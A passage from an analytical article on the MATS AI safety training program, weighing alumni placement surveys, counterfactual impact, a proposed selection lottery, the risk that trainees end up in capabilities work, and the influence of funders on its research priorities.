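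Kidd has good reason to look beyond what employers say they need, because existing organizations don't advertise for people to found new ones. The 2024 study says little about founders by design. But it also found that most small research organizations form around a connector, so starting more of them would require more connectors, whom MATS had chosen not to prioritize. New organizations would also compete for senior researchers. They would create jobs for iterators, but until they had trained their own supervisors, they would have to hire supervisors from organizations that already have too few.

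## Does MATS add researchers the field would not have had?

Most of the evidence about what happens to MATS alumni comes from MATS. In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

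That puts 78% of respondents in alignment, but more than half of the alumni did not reply. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so 78% was more likely too high than too low.

More recent figures come from MATS's recruitment notices. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded startups. MATS had counted 446 fellows by then, but in another call it limited both percentages to alumni who graduated before 2025, so they leave out everyone who has entered the job market since. It was still using that group for its autumn 2026 program, when the total had passed 500. MATS does not explain in the notices how it calculated the percentages. In 2024, it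 was looking up where each former scholar worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% comes from that work, it is better evidence than the survey.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. According to the analysis of the results, successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the figures are an upper bound. The figures are also hard to use because a table shows 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort at AI safety organizations, while the text beneath it gives 50% to 80% or more.

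### What would have happened otherwise

Even a perfectly measured placement rate would not show how many researchers MATS added, because some scholars might have entered the field without it. If 80 out of 100 scholars go on to work in AI safety and 60 of them would have done so anyway, the program's counterfactual impact is the other 20.

If MATS also got the other 60 started six months earlier, that head start adds 30 person-years. The 20 extra researchers contribute 60 person-years over three years, twice as much as the head start, but only 20 over one year, which is less than the head start. Both numbers shrink if employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

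Many scholars would probably have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and such motivated people would probably have kept looking for a way into the field. Kidd also told Haimes on Into AI Safety that MATS picks the best people rather than those for whom it can make the largest difference. A program that selects this way should have a high placement rate even if its scholars learn nothing from it.

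In his reply to Arb, Kidd said that MATS mainly accelerates people who might have become researchers anyway but would have taken much longer. Mentors are scarce, and he thought most scholars would otherwise have worked alone and hoped that one replied. He pointed out that many scholars had left well-paid industry jobs, or could have had them, but accepted stipends of $30 to $50 an hour. After the program, 63% of past scholars had applied for funding to continue as independent researchers for at least four months, and 85% of those applicants had received it. This shows that scholars were committed and that funders thought well of them, but both could have been true before they joined MATS.

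Scholars' answers about what they might have done without MATS only partly support Kidd. MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 scholars and allowed more than one answer. The most common was independent alignment research without a mentor, at 24%, and 13% said they might have done such research with a mentor. But 21% might have worked at a technology company outside alignment, so MATS may bring more people into the field than Kidd suggests.

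The 2024 survey also asked about published work, and 78% of those who answered thought that, without MATS, theirs would "possibly" or "probably" never have appeared. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. Only 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. That is a modest result for a program whose main purpose is acceleration, although a published paper is only one sign of progress. A few alumni reported harm, including one who thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

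New organizations are more persuasive evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said it would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organization, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Founders have reason to be generous to a program that helped them, and MATS quotes both men in its advertising. But they know how their organizations began, and one organization like Apollo could matter more than a large number of ordinary placements.

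How MATS helps also matters. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their resumes, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better resume may only help one qualified applicant get a job ahead of another. Employers still save time, though, if MATS has already done the screening.

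### The Arb evaluation

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), which prompted Kidd's reply, examined a different, cheaper program that puts newcomers into project teams for a few weeks. The camp's organizers commissioned the report, and Arb's directors were former participants, though the lead author investigated independently.

Arb looked at the publication records of 101 people from three online camps and found that 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields, so the camp had plausibly changed their careers. Arb also surveyed participants, and four of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else among the 249 people in the survey's scope, the rate is only 1.6%, but Arb settled on an estimate of 5% to 10%.

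A camp of 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000, or between $6,000 and $60,000 for each new researcher. Arb's middle estimates per new researcher were $12,000 and $30,000. By comparison, a year's grant for someone to build up their skills cost about $53,000.

Checking publications is better than asking people whether a program changed their lives, but Arb had no comparison group, and some of the eight might have started publishing without the camp. The number is also so small that two more or two fewer people would change the conversion rate by a quarter.

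Arb Research found no comparable estimate for MATS. Its method would work poorly there because MATS prefers applicants who already know the field, so counting people with no earlier research would miss most of the program's intended effect. Kidd objected mainly to Arb's comparison between paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year and creating a new one for about $40,000. He argued that funders can't hire good independent researchers unless someone has first trained them, and that the field lacked mentors more than money. Arb also left out the benefit to mentors, some of whom credit MATS with teaching them to lead research. The lead author agreed that this deserved a follow-up.

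An organizer of the camp accepted Kidd's account of what MATS scholars would otherwise do but rejected his picture of a pipeline, because careers are less linear than that. For example, someone who led a camp project one year joined another as a participant the next. This makes it hard to credit any one program with a researcher who has been through several.

### Choosing scholars by lottery

MATS could measure what it adds more directly by choosing some scholars at random. In 2026, an evaluation specialist checked 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants. In the forum discussion, a commenter who works in global health suggested that MATS shortlist its best applicants for one round, draw lots for the places and follow both groups for several years. The results might show that MATS gets people more jobs but not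 better ones, or that it makes them less likely to go into capabilities work.

Kidd had three objections. With AGI perhaps a few years away, he did not want to risk even a slightly weaker group of fellows, who might waste the best mentors' time. Mentors volunteer and choose their own fellows, so MATS cannot make them accept applicants chosen at random. The most important results, such as new organizations and influential research, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

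Kidd also suggested reasons to run a trial. It could show how fellowships compare with academic grants or public outreach, and whether he and his staff should be doing something else. MATS might also be choosing fellows badly, in which case it could improve quickly and cheaply. A panel of experts could judge fellows' research at the end of the program, which would shorten the wait for results.

The loss of quality would probably be small if MATS drew lots only among applicants near the cutoff. According to *MATS fellow selection*, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three rounds. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterward. These results cover only people MATS had admitted, so they do not show that a weak applicant would do as well as a strong one. But they suggest that MATS can't reliably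 distinguish the last person admitted from the first one rejected. A lottery would still be hard on someone who had earned a place and lost it in the draw.

One round would give only a rough answer. With 120 winners and 120 losers, the margin of error on the difference in placement rates would be about 11 percentage points, so it could detect the 20-point effect in the example above but not a 5-point effect. Placement rates also would not reflect the contribution of the rare founder who accounts for much of a round's value.

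The evaluation specialist preferred a cheaper design that avoids Kidd's objections. MATS could compare past applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, checking who in each group was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. This wouldn't require changing a cohort or overruling a mentor. The summer 2026 round left about 63 people on a waiting list, who could serve as a comparison group once enough time has passed. The comparison is harder for earlier rounds because each mentor's stream made its own decisions. Some near-misses will also have joined other fellowships, so the study would partly compare MATS with those programs. MATS would need to handle applicants' data properly, and it would learn more about fellows who barely got in than about its best ones.

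If AGI is close, this is the better choice, because a lottery in early 2027 might not produce useful results until 2028, whereas MATS already has several years of applications. Kidd has said that MATS is preparing a new impact analysis and that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of MATS, has investigated the program in detail. Coefficient Giving has not published those investigations, so outsiders can't check whether they address the counterfactual.

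### Dilution and work on capabilities

Other critics accept that MATS brings people into the field but doubt that this is good. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), Kidd responded to the criticism that programs like his were growing the field too fast. Critics feared that there would be too few jobs, that trainees would end up advancing AI capabilities, and that naive or overly deferential newcomers would make the field's thinking worse.

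MATS called these concerns "real and important". It responded to the concern about jobs by saying that some alumni's projects were attracting funding and hiring people. To address quality, it relied on selection and on a curriculum meant to give scholars breadth, depth and good habits of reasoning. It had also hired staff to help scholars with problems they might not want to raise with a mentor who was evaluating them.

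Kidd later became less sympathetic to the concern about quality. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he said he did not really understand it, because selective programs can keep their standards high and forums can moderate weak posts. A critic was much more pessimistic about this and offered a bet. Kidd admitted that he might be naive, but said that MATS's bar had risen every year and that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it.

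Higher standards address only part of the concern. Kidd has acknowledged that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about skill in carrying out research, usually in machine learning, and less about whether a fellow understands AI safety strategy. He considers this an advantage. But an excellent engineer can still be too deferential, which a tougher coding test will not detect.

The concern about capabilities is easier to quantify. Kidd estimated in a 2023 post that one additional safety researcher makes up for 5 to 10 additional capabilities researchers. A forum commenter illustrated the idea with invented figures. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. If the speed of progress toward AGI is proportional to the number of people building it, AGI arrives about 5% sooner, while safety work goes 50% faster. About 43%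 more safety work then gets done before AGI arrives.

Kidd has since raised his estimate to about 100 capabilities researchers, though he thinks 10 is also reasonable. He added that MATS's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. In the 2024 survey, the ratio was 35 to one. MATS first published the share in capabilities as 7%, then corrected it to 1.4% after removing people who were outside the survey's scope or had replied late. With the late replies included, it would have been 4.1%.

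Even at eight to one, MATS comes out well ahead on any of Kidd's estimates. But this assumes that a job on a safety team improves safety, which counting alumni cannot establish. Some alignment methods also make AI products more useful, which helps companies raise money and move faster. Kidd has noted serious disagreement over whether one of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has been good or bad for safety. Another critic argued that people worried about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that any benefit from training researchers looks small by comparison. Defenders of field-building replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm must also count the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophes as a benefit.

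### Urgent calls and rejected applicants

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) complained that AI safety organizations advertise an urgent need for people while their vacancies seem to attract hundreds of applicants with elite credentials. Fellowships have the same problem, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) asks them to at least send rejection letters that suggest other ways to improve and contribute.

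Kidd called it "deeply unfortunate" that rejection puts people off the field, but he defended the calls for urgency because so much is at stake. People rejected by Harvard or Google can usually go somewhere similar, but AI safety is too small to offer many second choices. He thought the best option for many rejected applicants was a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job, and he recognized that this would frustrate people who, like him, believe AGI is near. He liked the idea of publishing application statistics and offering tailored advice, but warned that the advice would be expensive.

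Haimes made a similar complaint to Kidd. He lives in Colorado and does not plan to move to the Bay Area, and he felt that the field had persuaded him to work on the problem and then given him no good way to do so. Kidd replied that MATS had always accepted remote participants, although he thinks people develop much better in person. MATS also gives other programs the names of at least 100 good mentors it has no room for. He hopes that training the strongest applicants first will produce the mentors who will later make room for everyone else.

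That could work, but the backlog is growing quickly. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs this year. If the field has 2,000 to 4,000 people and grows by 25%, it gains only 500 to 1,000 places. Some fellows attend several programs or return to a PhD, so the mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, but there is no general shortage of junior researchers. Żurek found that senior people were scarce, and people who call for urgency would mislead fewer applicants if they specified that this is where the shortage lies.

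### Funders and research priorities

Haimes also questioned how MATS decides which research to support. Kidd had told him that early on he studied how Coefficient Giving made funding decisions and tried to reproduce the process. MATS assembled a committee of the experts the funder consulted, or would have consulted, and used their advice to choose mentors. Haimes thought this meant MATS chose mentors according to what would get the program funded, which he saw as a warning sign.

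Kidd rejected that description. He said the funder had discussed research priorities with MATS more closely early on, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting the funder. Other funders had been more particular about what they would support. For summer 2026, 30 advisers reviewed 275 prospective mentors. MATS accepted the top 10% and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. It decided on the rest using past fellows' ratings and its own view of which neglected research directions deserved a chance.

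This is a reasonable defense against the charge that a funder dictates MATS's research, but a funder does not need to give instructions if the program has already adopted its advisers' judgment. That judgment also affects how MATS measures success. Kidd told Haimes that MATS can decide which job placements matter most by asking its mentor committee which organizations are best, or by looking at which ones Coefficient Giving supports. If those experts favor the wrong research, MATS will train people to do it, place them in organizations that do it, and count the placements as successes.
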